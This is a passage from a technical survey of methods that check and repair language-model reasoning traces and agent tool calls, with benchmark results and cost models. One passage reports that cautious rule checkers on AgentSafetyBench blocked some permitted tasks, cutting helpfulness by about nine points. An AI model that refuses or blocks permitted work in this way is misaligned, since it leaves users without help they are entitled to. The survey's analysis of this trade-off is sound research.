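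Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of factual questions. They compared it with multi-agent debate, in which several instances of a model discuss the answer. SAVER's exact-match accuracy was about half a point higher on average, with differences ranging from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

The effect on detected violations was much larger. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 81% of SAVER's final traces had no detected violation, compared with 37% for debate and 25% for ordinary traces. But Yuan and colleagues counted violations with the same auditing procedure that guides the repairs. Any violation the procedure misses would go uncounted both before and after repair, so these figures don't show how many traces were sound.

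Tests of SAVER's individual components suggest that the repairs did not improve the answers. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 44.0% without repair and 43.7% with the full system. On a similar dataset, it was 48.1% without repair and 47.7% with the full system. A single ordinary trace reached 38.3% on HotpotQA. SAVER's advantage over it probably comes from generating several traces and choosing among them.

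### Self-correction without outside feedback

The simplest repair is to ask the model to review its own work. Chen and Ma cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), by Jie Huang and colleagues, as evidence that this is unreliable for reasoning without good external feedback.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $a$, and a review fixes a wrong answer with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. Accuracy after the review is

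$$a(1-h) + (1-a)g$$

which is an improvement only if $(1-a)g > ah$. At 80% accuracy, the review must fix wrong answers more than four times as often as it spoils right ones, and at 95% accuracy, more than 19 times as often. A system that revises only what a reliable checker has flagged keeps $h$ low. A model that reviews itself may also lack the knowledge that would reveal the mistake.

More recent results are mixed. Self-verification slightly lowered accuracy in the SAFE experiments, but in the VeryTrace experiments, prompting a model to question its own draft nearly doubled its accuracy on kinship puzzles. Yuan and colleagues found that Self-Refine, in which the model alternates between criticising and revising its answer, scored 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than a single trace in all 18 combinations. Choosing between two sampled answers scored higher than Self-Refine in every combination.

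These results contradict the strong claim in the title of Huang's paper, at least for some models and tasks. They don't show that self-correction is a good use of the extra computation, and none comes from the strongest models of 2026.

### Feedback that identifies the conflict

Feedback from outside the model can also be too vague to help. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tested this on formal encodings of problems, not prose steps. A language model translates a scheduling or seating problem into Answer Set Programming, a language for stating possible choices and the constraints on them. A solver then finds a solution or proves that none exists. If none exists, the message "no answer set" doesn't indicate whether the model added a false constraint or the original problem is unsolvable.

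Sarkar's system therefore looks for a *minimal unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that conflict with each other but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. Suppose the encoding of a seating plan requires Ann to sit to the left of Bea, Bea to the left of Carl, Carl to the left of Ann, and Dora at the end of the row. The system tries removing each constraint in turn. The conflict remains without Dora's constraint, so the system drops that constraint. Removing any of the other three would allow a solution, so those three form the core. This takes one call to the solver per constraint, and the core it finds is not necessarily the smallest in the encoding.

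The test set had 77 problems, of which 14 had no solution. An answer counted as correct if it was a valid solution or a justified report that none existed. The main model was a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0% |
| Written reasoning, no solver | 98.7% |
| Solver, no repair | 84.4% |
| Solver, repair with generic error messages | 88.3% |
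| Solver, repair with minimal cores | 89.6% |

The two kinds of feedback differed by a single problem, which is well within noise ($p = 1.0$). All twelve failures without repair were scheduling problems that required the model to encode counts, such as how many workers cover a day. Repair with cores solved four of them. Ordinary written reasoning did better than any version with the solver, and Sarkar concludes that the solver's advantage is its proofs, not its accuracy.

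The feedback mattered far more for DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sarkar describes as the weaker model. With generic messages, it returned invalid solutions to 11 of the 14 unsolvable problems. With cores, it did so for only one. It had returned none when it answered directly, so generic repair introduced the failure.

One of these problems is to colour four regions, each bordering all the others, with three colours. After the generic message, the model weakened the rule that neighbours must differ, and the solver returned a colouring in which two neighbours shared a colour. After the message with the core, the model left the rule unchanged and correctly reported that no solution exists.

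Sarkar credits the core for this difference, but the message with the core also includes an instruction, absent from the generic one, to leave the encoding unchanged if the problem really has no solution. In the colouring example, the core was a single constraint, so it did little to narrow down the fault. A generic message with the same instruction might have worked nearly as well, and testing one would separate the two effects.

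Cores also can't help if the model omits a constraint. The encoding then has solutions, the solver returns one, and nothing prompts a repair.

### Blocking illegal steps

*Constrained decoding* blocks faulty steps before the model writes them. Before each token is chosen, the system sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to a legal text to zero, and the model samples from the rest. In the kinship puzzle, after "Ann is Carl's", the system could exclude "aunt" and leave "mother".

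Developers mostly use this method to enforce formats such as JSON. *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) extended it to rules about content. In its chess experiment, a program tracked the board and allowed only tokens that could complete a legal move. Nine open models each played 20 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of five difficulty levels, with and without the constraint.

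| | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Game ended by an illegal move | 897 | 0 |
| Lost by checkmate | 3 | 898 |
| Drawn | 0 | 2 |

The unconstrained models made about five moves on average before an illegal one. The constraint eliminated illegal moves, but the models still won no games. A legal move can be a bad one, just as a valid inference may not lead to the answer. The models also could not reason before each move, which may have made them play worse.

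Ma and Hu's other experiment used resolution, a proof method in which the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x" together give "A or B". The proof is complete when it reaches a contradiction. The task was to refute the claim that $n+1$ pigeons can fit into $n$ holes without sharing. With two holes, none of the nine models completed a correct proof in 50 unconstrained attempts, but all of them succeeded every time with the constraint. In informal trials, GPT-5 solved this case without a constraint but failed with three holes, producing 74 valid steps and then a false claim to have reached a contradiction.

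The constraint probably contributes more to the result here than in chess. A finite set of variables allows only a finite number of different clauses. If the program also blocks repetitions, as Ma and Hu suggest, even random valid steps will eventually reach the contradiction. A comparison with random choices would show how much the language model contributed.

The program must also list every legal step, which takes more and more computation as a proof grows. For three holes, Ma and Hu could not complete the experiments until they prevented the model from writing clauses longer than necessary. Even then, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model slowed from 24.7 tokens per second on a proof of 126 clauses to 5.5 on one of 627.

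### How blocking changes what a model writes

Ma and Hu say that constrained decoding preserves the relative probabilities of legal outputs. This is true for the next token but not for a whole step. Suppose a model continues "Ann is" with "Carl's" 60% of the time and "Bea's" 40% of the time. After "Carl's" it writes "aunt" with probability 0.99 and "mother" with probability 0.01, and after "Bea's" it always writes "mother".

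The two legal sentences, "Carl's mother" and "Bea's mother", then have probabilities of 0.006 and 0.4. Under constrained decoding, the model still writes "Carl's" 60% of the time, because that token can begin a legal sentence, and "mother" is then the only legal continuation. The sentence about Carl therefore makes up 60% of the outputs, although it has only 1.5% of the legal sentences' total probability. Here that sentence is true and useful, but the method can also make a model write text that it would otherwise almost never produce. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods exist to reduce this distortion but need many samples per prompt.

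A less restrictive option is to constrain only the formal parts of a trace. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces LogicGuide, which lets a model write freely until it opens a marked block for an inference. Inside the block, a theorem prover supplies all the conclusions that follow in one step, and the model chooses one, then restates it in ordinary language. In the kinship puzzle, if the model had formalised the facts and the kinship rule correctly, the available conclusions would include "Ann is Carl's mother" but not "Ann is Carl's aunt".

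The prover guarantees that each inference is valid, but not that the model formalised the problem correctly. Still, guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because they had left out a negation. More often, a bad formalisation left the model unable to derive anything. When no inferences remained, LogicGuide returned "nothing". Guided models declined to answer in 78% of these cases, though their prompts contained no examples of declining, whereas unguided models usually guessed.

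On 60 problems about which calendar actions a set of rules allows, LogicGuide raised the accuracy of GPT-3 from 61.6% to 80.0% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66.7% to 78.3%. These models are now several generations old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current models. LogicGuide controls which inferences a model can make, but not what the model does with them. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo derived from the given rules that Sam, a snake, was also a sheep, then dismissed this valid conclusion as a contradiction and stopped.

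### How a strict format can limit computation

Banerjee and colleagues argue that a very strict output format can limit what a model is able to compute. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model must answer in a single token, after one pass through its layers. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, under certain assumptions about numerical precision, such a pass can be simulated by a circuit in the class TC⁰, whose depth stays fixed as the input grows.

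Some problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, such as whether Ann is an ancestor of Dora in a huge family tree. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NL, as most complexity theorists believe, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve every case of this problem in a single token.

By the same theory, a suitable model that can write intermediate steps can simulate any computation whose length is polynomial in the input size, using one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the format from the answer alone to reasoning followed by an answer, and prove that this restores the lost ability.

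Their proof covers only formats with a finite number of possible outputs, so it applies to a strict answer format but not to a rule about individual steps that lets a trace grow as long as necessary. It also concerns what some model could compute in principle, not how well a given model reasons.

CRANE, the resulting method, leaves the model unconstrained until it opens a formula with double angle brackets, then enforces the format until the brackets close. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which the answer is a formula. Across nine open models, CRANE was 2 to 10 points more accurate than unconstrained reasoning and 3 to 18 points more accurate than constraining the whole output.

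| Accuracy on GSM-Symbolic | Constraint throughout | Unconstrained reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The tests limited outputs to 600 tokens, a severe restriction for reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. The figures probably understate what these models can do, especially when they reason freely.

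A second test supports the explanation that constraints do harm when they leave no room for reasoning. On FOLIO, where the models translated arguments into formal logic, the required format let them reason in comments. Constraining the whole output gave higher accuracy than unconstrained reasoning for all three models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 32.0% without a constraint, 39.4% with a constraint throughout, and 46.3% with CRANE.

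CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Reason Popper-ly works on finished text, so Chen and Ma could also apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude through their public interfaces.

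## What does a check-and-repair loop guarantee?

Suppose a system checks the steps of a trace against a set of rules, returns the trace only if every checker returns "pass", and otherwise repairs it or abstains. If the checkers are sound and state extraction gives them the right values, every returned trace satisfies every encoded rule, because a sound checker with the right values would not pass a trace that broke its rule.

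This guarantee covers each returned trace, whereas the bounds for learned scorers hold only on average over many problems. It also doesn't depend on the quality of the repairs, because a bad repair fails the next check. Worse repairs only make the system abstain more often.

### Soundness from the checker, answers from the model

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) made this argument for planning. In its framework, a language model proposes a complete plan, several critics test it, and a controller returns their objections to the model as the next prompt. Hard critics test correctness, for instance whether each action is possible at its point in the plan. Soft critics judge style or preferences, and may themselves be language models.

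The system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it, so the plan is as sound as those critics. Whether the system finds a plan depends on what the model can propose. With a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic, a language model solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking task, within 15 rounds. With the names of the objects and actions disguised, it solved only about 10%. The guarantee was the same in both cases because VAL had accepted every plan the system returned.

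*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) applied the same loop to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on harder problems. In some domains, a smaller and cheaper model in the loop did as well or better.

VAL tests a plan against a description of the domain, which lists the preconditions and effects of each action. If the description of a delivery problem omitted the fact that trucks need fuel, VAL would accept a plan in which a truck runs out of fuel. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model draft these descriptions and that human experts correct them.

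### Checking a trace while the model writes it

Kambhampati is also an author of interwhen, the system of Bhat and colleagues, which applies the idea to unfinished traces. It works on a single trace as follows:

1. **Poll the trace.** In puzzles and programming tasks, the system sets a checkpoint after every 40 paragraph breaks. In agent tasks, every tool call and tool response is a checkpoint.
2. **Extract the state.** A copy of the model (a *fork*) continues from the checkpoint with an extra prompt that asks for the current state. In a logic puzzle about houses, for example, the fork lists the assignments it is sure of in JSON. The main trace never includes this text. For tool calls, a program reads the arguments directly, and a small language model extracts any other values from the user's message.
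3. **Run the checkers.** The relevant checkers run in parallel while the main model continues to write.
4. **Intervene.** If a checker finds a violation, the system stops the model, deletes everything after the checkpoint, adds feedback, and lets the model continue from there.
5. **Give up.** If the number of retries exceeds a set limit, the system abstains.

In trace B of the kinship puzzle, the model might already have written "great-aunt" by the time a checker flagged "aunt". The system would delete "great-aunt", keep "aunt", and insert the feedback after it. A returned trace can therefore contain both a false step and its correction, so the guarantee applies to the state at the last check, not to every sentence.

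Deleting text is easy, but an agent can't always undo an action such as cancelling an order, so the checkers for tool calls run before the tool does.

If extraction returns no value, the checker returns "unknown" and the model continues. The guarantee is therefore only that no checker has found a violation, and some checkers may have lacked the information to detect one. For example, the refund checker needs the customer's payment method. An agent that never looked this up could cancel the order and send the money to the wrong place. A stricter system could block the action until the value was available, but this would cause more delays and abstentions.

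### From a policy document to checkers

Claude Opus 4.7 reads the rules from a policy document in ordinary language, along with a description of the tools. It writes a checking function for each rule and a map that assigns each function to certain states. For the refund rule, the function compares the refund's target with the payment's source, and the map assigns it to the tool call that cancels an order.

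The formal specification may differ from the policy, and the code may differ from the specification. To rule out the second kind of error, a language model writes the specification, the code, and a Lean proof that the code matches the specification. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again.

A person still has to compare the specification with the policy, but this means reading much less than the full code. Bhat and colleagues made this comparison for all 20 rules of a telecom policy from τ²-bench and found no mismatches. Generating the telecom checkers cost about $2.

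A proof about a function doesn't show that the system applies the function to the right cases. Bhat and colleagues quote one rule that returns the credit for a cancelled order to the source of payment, and another that also allows refunds to a gift card. If the map assigned the first rule's function to cases under the second rule, the system would block permitted refunds even though the proof was valid.

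An agent scored 83.77% on the telecom tasks with the Lean checkers, 87.70% with hand-validated Python checkers, and 32.17% with no checkers. The gap between the Lean and Python checkers could be noise, as there were only 114 tasks.

### A Markov model of errors and repairs

When extraction makes errors, the guarantee no longer holds, but checking may still be better than not checking. To find out when it is, Bhat and colleagues model a trace as a Markov chain with two states, compliant and violating, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A trace is compliant if it breaks no rule at the current step, so it can become compliant again after a correction.

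Without checks, a compliant trace breaks a rule at the next step with probability $\delta$, and a violating trace recovers with probability $\gamma$. If $q_t$ is the probability of compliance at step $t$, then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,q_t + \gamma\,(1-q_t)$$

In the long run, this approaches $\gamma/(\gamma+\delta)$. With an error rate of 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.1, long-run compliance is 67%.

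Checking adds four more probabilities. The table gives two invented sets of values.

| | Meaning | Good feedback | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta'$ | no alarm when the trace is compliant | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| $\beta$ | an alarm when the trace is violating | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ | the trace stays compliant after a false alarm | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $\phi_{\text{fix}}$ | feedback repairs a real violation | 0.7 | 0.1 |
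| | **Long-run compliance** | **93%** | **27%** |

With checks, a compliant trace stays compliant with probability $a$, and a violating one recovers with probability $b$:

$$a = \beta'(1-\delta) + (1-\beta')\,\phi_{\text{safe}}, \qquad b = \beta\,\phi_{\text{fix}} + (1-\beta)\,\gamma$$

Long-run compliance is then $b/(1-a+b)$. With good feedback, $a = 0.949$ and $b = 0.64$, so compliance is $0.64/0.691$, or 93%. With poor feedback, $a = 0.725$ and $b = 0.1$, so compliance is $0.1/0.375$, or 27%, far below the 67% without checks.

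Both systems detect 90% of violations, so detection doesn't explain the difference. If the repairs are poor ($\phi_{\text{fix}} = 0.1$) but the other values are good, compliance is 66%, about the same as without checks. If the repairs are good but false alarms are frequent and harmful, compliance is 70%. Compliance falls well below the level without checks only when both problems occur together.

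The first theorem states the general condition. Checking gives at least as much long-run compliance as no checking if and only if

$$\frac{\gamma}{\delta} \le \frac{b}{1-a}$$

Each side of the condition is the recovery rate divided by the error rate. In this example, the left side is 2, and the right side is 12.5 with good feedback and 0.36 with poor feedback. If a model never recovers by itself ($\gamma = 0$), the condition always holds, because unaided compliance eventually falls to zero.

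The second theorem covers traces of any fixed length that start out compliant. Checking never lowers the probability of compliance at any step if three conditions hold:

- A compliant trace is at least as likely to stay compliant as a violating one is to recover by itself ($1-\delta \ge \gamma$).
- Feedback repairs violations at least as often as the model does unaided ($\phi_{\text{fix}} \ge \gamma$).
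- Either there are no false alarms ($\beta' = 1$), or a false alarm does no more damage than an ordinary step ($\phi_{\text{safe}} \ge 1-\delta$).

The good-feedback system fails the last condition, because it has some false alarms and 0.9 is less than 0.95. Its compliance after one step is 94.9%, compared with 95% without checks, but after two steps it is 93.3%, compared with 90.8%. Bhat and colleagues suggest milder feedback where false alarms are likely, such as asking the model to consider a suggestion "if appropriate". Milder feedback might also make the model more likely to ignore a correct objection.

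Their main text defines a trace as compliant when no checker reports a violation. Under that definition, $\beta$ and $\beta'$ would both automatically equal 1, and the theorems would not account for extraction errors. The appendix, which contains the proofs, defines a trace as compliant when it satisfies the rules themselves, and the theorems make sense only under this definition.

Even then, they only compare a system with and without checks, and don't bound how often the output breaks a rule. The model also leaves out abstention and assumes that repairs succeed at a constant rate, although a language model that has ignored one objection may be more likely to ignore the next.

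Bhat and colleagues fitted the model to two telecom rules whose compliance can be read directly from logs. They estimated $\delta = 0.45$ and $\gamma = 0$ without checks, and perfect detection and repair with checks. From these estimates, the model predicts long-run compliance of 0% without checks, compared with a measured 62%, and 69% with checks, compared with a measured 100%.

They claim only that the direction of the change agrees, since real tasks are short. Another likely reason for the gap is that the model counts a violation as having happened before the feedback repairs it, whereas interwhen checks a tool call before it runs. The 62% is also higher than the 55% the model predicts after a single unaided step, so many tasks may have offered little chance to break these rules.

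### Errors in state extraction

Measured extraction errors are rare. In about 12,000 states from maze puzzles, the fork gave a wrong value five times and no value 15 times. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, where a program reads the arguments, or in 398 values that a 3-billion-parameter model extracted from user messages. With a sample of 398, the model's true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Replacing the small model with GPT-5.4 changed the agent's score by 0.02 points.

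These results look much better than those for translating free text into logic, but the task is easier. The system mostly avoids translation because it checks the agent's tool calls, which already have named fields, rather than its reasoning. A correctly extracted value can still be false. If the agent states the wrong payment method in its trace and the extractor copies it, a refund to the wrong account can pass the check.

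As with a learned scorer, rare misses matter more when the model seldom follows the rule. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of breaking the rule, and the checks raise no false alarms but miss one violation in a thousand, about 0.9% of the returned traces break the rule.

### Rules missing from the policy

Missing rules had a much larger effect than extraction errors. In the main telecom experiment, the agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, worked alone and had all the customer's information from the start. The reward, averaged over four runs, requires both the right final state and the right actions.

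| Checks | Reward | Right final state | Right actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.17% | 35.00% | 76.23% |
| From the policy | 42.11% | 42.00% | 81.10% |
| From the policy and traces | 71.10% | 81.20% | 89.68% |
| From the policy, traces and request | 87.70% | 90.80% | 98.80% |

The last column covers only the 20 tasks for which the benchmark provides this measure.

Checkers generated from the policy alone added ten points, but more than half the attempts still failed. The researchers then ran the unaided model on ten training tasks and inspected the traces for gaps in the policy. When they found one, they corrected the policy and regenerated the checkers. One correction required a data top-up of exactly 2GB. Such rules added another 29 points on separate test tasks.

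This gain shows how incomplete the written policy was, but the method would probably achieve less elsewhere. The benchmark has a fixed definition of the right outcome, which reveals the missing rules. A company that deploys an agent may learn of a missing rule only when someone complains.

The last set of checks added 16.6 points. A 3-billion-parameter model reads the customer's request and lists the tool calls it requires, and the system tests whether the agent has made them before the conversation ends. These checks catch unfinished work, which a policy about permitted actions may not cover. However, the model writes the list during the task, so nobody reviews it first, and the system can't detect a required action that the list leaves out. Used alone, these checks raised the reward only to 38.67%.

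The same checkers also worked with other models. The table below shows rewards in percent, without checks and with all of them. The other benchmark in the table is the travel-booking part of VitaBench, which provides no policy.

| | Telecom, agent alone | Telecom, with a simulated customer | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 32.2 → 87.7 | 24.6 → 55.3 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 → 84.3 | 37.3 → 59.2 | 17.0 → 23.0 |
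| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.5 → 94.7 | 44.5 → 59.4 | 23.5 → 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 55.0 → 57.7 |

All three models gained less when a simulated customer could also act on the system, probably in part because the checkers control only the agent. The gains were smaller still on VitaBench, which has no policy document to translate, so a language model has to generate the rules.

### Vague rules and blocked actions

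Some rules don't specify which actions they forbid. AgentSafetyBench, a collection of tasks with safety risks, describes failures to avoid, such as calling a tool before obtaining the necessary information. Whoever writes a checker for this rule has to decide which information is necessary. The checker will block useful actions if it requires too much information and allow unsafe ones if it requires too little.

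Bhat and colleagues made their checkers cautious. The benchmark separates tasks an agent can complete safely from those it can't, and a lower helpfulness score is better on the second kind.

| Checks | Safety | Helpfulness, safe tasks | Helpfulness, unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.75% | 98.24% | 72.32% |
| From the policy | 58.34% | 95.38% | 64.74% |
| From the policy and request | 72.31% | 89.26% | 59.20% |

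The full set of checks raised safety by almost 24 points but lowered helpfulness by nine points on tasks that were safe to complete. More than a quarter of the outcomes still counted as unsafe, and the agent often continued to help with tasks it should have refused. The checks were therefore too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Language models assigned both scores, so some of these cases may be scoring errors.

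*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that it is infeasible to write sound verifiers for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. It adds that people can more easily mistake a language model for a competent critic on these tasks, because they have no reliable verdict to compare with the model's.

### Valid steps that don't fit the problem

A step can also satisfy every rule and still be the wrong step. In the kinship puzzle, a model could correctly derive that Bea is Dora's aunt and then answer "aunt", although the question was about Ann. Every step would pass a check against a kinship table.

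*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics. The question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 3^2 = 9$ joules. A model instead calculates the object's momentum, $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ kg·m/s. The arithmetic and the units are right, so a checker that tests these accepts the step.

One solution is to divide the work between a checking program and a process reward model. The generator writes each step as an operation from a fixed library, its inputs, and a result with units. The checking program repeats the calculation and discards the step if the result or the units are wrong. The process reward model then ranks the remaining steps by how well they fit the problem.

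The team trained the scorer only on steps that the program accepted. GPT-5.2 made the bad examples by taking a correct step and proposing a different formula, or a different variable with the same unit, such as the final velocity instead of the initial velocity. The program then recalculated the result, so the altered step passed every check. Most of the errors Chi and Wang planted, by contrast, were invalid steps.

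For a correct step $s^+$ and an altered step $s^-$, training minimises

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 0.5 - (R(s^+) - R(s^-))\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the score, between 0 and 1. The loss is zero once the correct step leads by at least 0.5. Because both steps pass the checks, the scorer can't learn to separate them by looking for bad arithmetic. But the label "wrong" depends on GPT-5.2's judgement, and the planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own.

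The researchers used 140,000 examples of each kind. They tested the scorer on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection on six sets of mathematics problems.

| | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 48.1% |
| Best other scorer in the comparison | 73.5 | 49.4% |
| New scorer alone | 68.8 | 47.8% |
| New scorer with the program | 74.2 | 51.5% |

Without the program, the scorer did no better than majority voting, which is plausible because it had not been trained on ordinary calculation errors. Combining the two worked best of the methods tested, though the lead on ProcessBench was small. In a separate test of the components, ordinary scorer training added 3.4 points of F1, and training on the planted errors added another 3.8. The paper's text and tables differ on some other results, such as the size of the gain on olympiad problems.

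A more direct test used 100 longer mathematics problems. In 21% of cases, the Python code the model wrote contained flawed reasoning but ran without raising an error. With the new system, the rate was 5%.

The scorer doesn't guarantee the choice of step, because its output is still a prediction. The guarantee about calculations is also incomplete. A language model first extracts the given quantities from the problem, and it gets all of them right 95.2% of the time. Otherwise, the program may accept calculations that are correct but use the wrong numbers. The library covers 94.2% of steps, so if coverage is independent from step to step, only about 55% of ten-step traces are fully covered.

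When the program can't check an operation, the scorer judges both its validity and its fit. Zi and colleagues trained the scorer to do this by adding ordinary errors to the training data for these operations. The program abstained on 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus but on 38.5% in geometry. The system's accuracy was higher than a standard process reward model's by 4.5 points in algebra and calculus and by 3.2 points in geometry.

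## Which approach achieves more for the same compute?

When a trace breaks a rule at step 90, best-of-N discards the 89 good steps before it, while a step-level system can keep them. Step-level methods should therefore need less compute on long traces, and we can estimate the difference with a simple model of compute use.

### A cost model

Suppose a trace has $L$ steps, the generator gets each step right with probability $q$ if the earlier steps are right, and a perfect checker uses no compute. A trace is valid with probability $q^L$, so a system that samples complete traces generates an average of $1/q^L$ traces, or $L/q^L$ steps, for each valid one. A system that resamples each bad step until one passes needs an average of $1/q$ attempts per position, or $L/q$ steps in total.

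A third option is to stop at the first error and restart from the beginning, which takes $(1/q^L - 1)/(1-q)$ steps on average. The table shows the average number of steps per valid trace for $q = 0.95$.

| Length of trace | Sample whole traces | Restart at the first error | Resample the bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 56 | 36 | 21 |
| 100 steps | 16,900 | 3,360 | 105 |

For 100 steps, stopping early saves 80% of the work, but keeping the valid prefix saves more than 99%.

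Real checks have a cost, which makes it worthwhile to check less often. Suppose the system checks every $m$ steps, discards the whole block if it contains an error, and pays as much for each check as for writing $c$ steps. The total is then

$$\frac{L}{m}\cdot\frac{m+c}{q^m}$$

With $L = 100$ and $c = 5$, checking every step takes as much compute as writing 632 steps, compared with 251 steps for checking every ten and 349 for checking every twenty. Interwhen also checks puzzle traces only at intervals.

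### Where the model is too simple

In the mathematical model, every error is fatal, but reasoning models often correct themselves. If a reasoning model repairs nine out of ten of its own errors, the effective $q$ rises from 0.95 to 0.995, and whole-trace sampling needs only about 165 steps per correct 100-step trace. If only the answer matters, most of the advantage of step-level methods then disappears. Under the strict definition of compliance, however, a trace with a corrected error still breaks the rule.

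Resampling also works only if a good continuation exists. A valid prefix may not lead to a solution, and a model can propose the same bad step every time. In such cases, starting a new trace may take less compute. On the trace by Qwen3-14B described earlier, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.89 at the start to 0.19, so a new trace would have been much more likely to succeed than another attempt from the last prefix.

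If a checker misses one bad step in ten, an accepted step is valid with probability $0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.1)$, or 99.5%, and a trace of 100 accepted steps is fully valid only 59% of the time. Sampling whole traces gives the same 59% if the same checker tests every step, so in this model the method that uses less compute is no less reliable.

### Costs that token counts leave out

Most papers measure compute in generated tokens, which leaves out the computation of a scorer that only reads traces. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) also estimates arithmetic operations, using a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and, as the scorer, a process reward model with 7 billion. With 25 traces per problem, a plain majority vote and a vote weighted by the scorer both used about 14,800 tokens, but the plain vote took 45 trillion operations and the weighted vote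 253 trillion.

The difference comes from the models' sizes. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so writing 14,800 tokens takes the generator about 44 trillion operations, and reading them takes the scorer about 207 trillion.

At similar compute, a plain vote over more traces can be more accurate than a vote weighted by the scorer. A weighted vote over five traces took 52 trillion operations and was right on 54.5% of problems, averaged over five benchmarks. A plain vote over 25 traces took 45 trillion and was right on 56.2%. The weighted vote was more accurate only on MATH, the source of the scorer's training problems, by 78.0% to 76.5%.

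Training a scorer can also take a lot of compute. Xiong and colleagues trained gates, small add-ons that accept or reject steps, and each gate took about 200 hours on a node of H200 processors. With the gate, Qwen3-14B completed an evaluation run in 1.26 hours on six H200s, compared with 8.81 hours for a majority vote over eight traces. If a run covers all 293 test problems and the hardware is comparable, the gate has to handle about 7,800 problems to save as much time as its training took.

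The figures reported for explicit checkers are also incomplete. Bhat and colleagues spent $2 on generating the telecom checkers, but this excludes the work of comparing the specifications with the policy. Their token counts include the text the system generates for verification, but not the running time of the solvers. With all its checks, the telecom agent wrote 3% fewer tokens than without them, probably because the feedback cut off unproductive reasoning. On AgentSafetyBench, however, the full set of checks increased the count by 32%.

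Either approach can have the lower latency. Whole traces can run in parallel, so with enough hardware eight take little longer than one, whereas a system that rejects a step has to wait for the replacement. Interwhen reduces this delay by checking steps while the model continues to write.

### Puzzles and code with exact checkers

Bhat and colleagues compared interwhen with three other methods on puzzles and programming tasks, using a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The puzzles involve making 24 from four numbers, counting turns in a maze, finding directions on a map (SpatialMap), and assigning attributes to houses from clues (ZebraLogic). In the programming tasks, which come from the Verina benchmark, the model writes either code or specifications in Lean.

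In all three baselines, the model judges its own work. In best-of-4, it scores four complete traces. In generate-and-test, it criticises a finished solution and tries again, up to four times. In tree search, it rates partial solutions with labels such as "likely" or "impossible", and the system keeps the best two. Interwhen instead uses exact checkers: short programs, the solver Z3, or the Lean compiler.

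The table gives accuracy in percent, with tokens relative to a single trace in brackets. Interwhen works on one trace here, without restarts.

| | Single trace | Generate-and-test | interwhen | Best-of-4 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 96.1 (1.2×) | 97.2 (0.6×) | 97.4 (4.0×) | 95.0 (9.4×) |
| Maze | 88.5 | 88.9 (1.2×) | 97.7 (1.3×) | 88.6 (4.0×) | 90.3 (7.5×) |
| SpatialMap | 74.7 | 73.9 (1.1×) | 84.7 (1.5×) | 74.9 (4.0×) | 75.6 (6.7×) |
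| ZebraLogic | 95.5 | 98.5 (1.1×) | 98.5 (1.1×) | 99.3 (3.9×) | 17.2 (8.6×) |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2 | 92.7 (1.2×) | 92.2 (1.0×) | 96.8 (3.9×) | 1.2 (8.8×) |
| Verina, code | 56.1 | 53.4 (1.1×) | 71.6 (1.3×) | 56.6 (4.0×) | 51.9 (16.8×) |
| Verina, specifications | 25.4 | 25.9 (1.1×) | 37.0 (1.3×) | 27.0 (4.0×) | 29.6 (18.3×) |

Interwhen's lead is large on mazes, maps and code. The paper claims that interwhen beats generate-and-test on every dataset and model, but this isn't true for ZebraLogic. On that dataset, the two methods scored about the same with Qwen3, and generate-and-test scored more than two points higher with a smaller Gemma model. Best-of-4 also scored higher on ZebraLogic than a single trace with interwhen, though it used nearly four times as many tokens.

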